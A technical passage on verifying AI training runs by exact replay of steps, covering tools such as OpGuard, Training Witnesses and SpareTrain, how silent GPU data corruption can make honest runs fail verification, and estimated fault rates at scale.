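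OpGuard has a mode for comparing runs that split their matrix multiplications across different numbers of GPUs. In this mode, every GPU performs the full computation, which removes the differences in rounding but also loses the benefit of splitting the work.

A trainer can avoid the problem by replaying steps on its own machine during the run. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a program next to the trainer's software replays about 1% of the steps and compares the resulting optimizer state and a hash computed from the weights with the recorded values. The hash allows no tolerance, so the replay has to agree exactly, but it runs on the hardware that produced the original step. An outside verifier then checks the signed record without repeating any training, but has to trust that the trainer did not tamper with the checking program.

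### Hardware faults that look like cheating

Exact comparison also exposes *silent data corruption*, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. ByteDance's engineers once started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, and a defective GPU made the loss spike at different steps in some runs but not in others.

It can be very hard to prove afterwards that a particular GPU was at fault. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs by repeatedly replaying the work that had revealed each fault. Some gave a wrong result every time, others as rarely as about once in 100 million replays. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. In Verde's dispute procedure, an honest trainer with a defective GPU might replay the disputed steps correctly and so contradict its own recorded hash, as a cheat might.

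A large run will probably have several of these faults. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million. Meta's figures, which Zheng and colleagues cite, imply about one per 3.2 million. At the higher rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs for 90 days would have about 11 incidents. If each one corrupted a different segment out of 800, a verifier who checked 29 segments at random would find at least one mismatch in about a third of honest runs.

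Trainers can reduce this risk by catching faults as they happen and repeating the affected steps. Exact agreement makes this easier, because two groups of GPUs that are working correctly should produce identical results from the same batch. To investigate a suspected fault, Zheng and colleagues' system compares hashes from two such groups, which slows training by 3% during the comparison. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, performs every operation twice throughout training, and keeps the overhead between 3% and 14% by using time when the GPUs would otherwise be idle.

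Some faults will still get through. A verifier can limit the damage by starting each replay from the trainer's recorded checkpoint, so that a brief fault affects only its own segment and not later ones. The verifier then has to decide how many mismatched segments to accept. A dishonest trainer could use that allowance to alter a few segments and blame the hardware.
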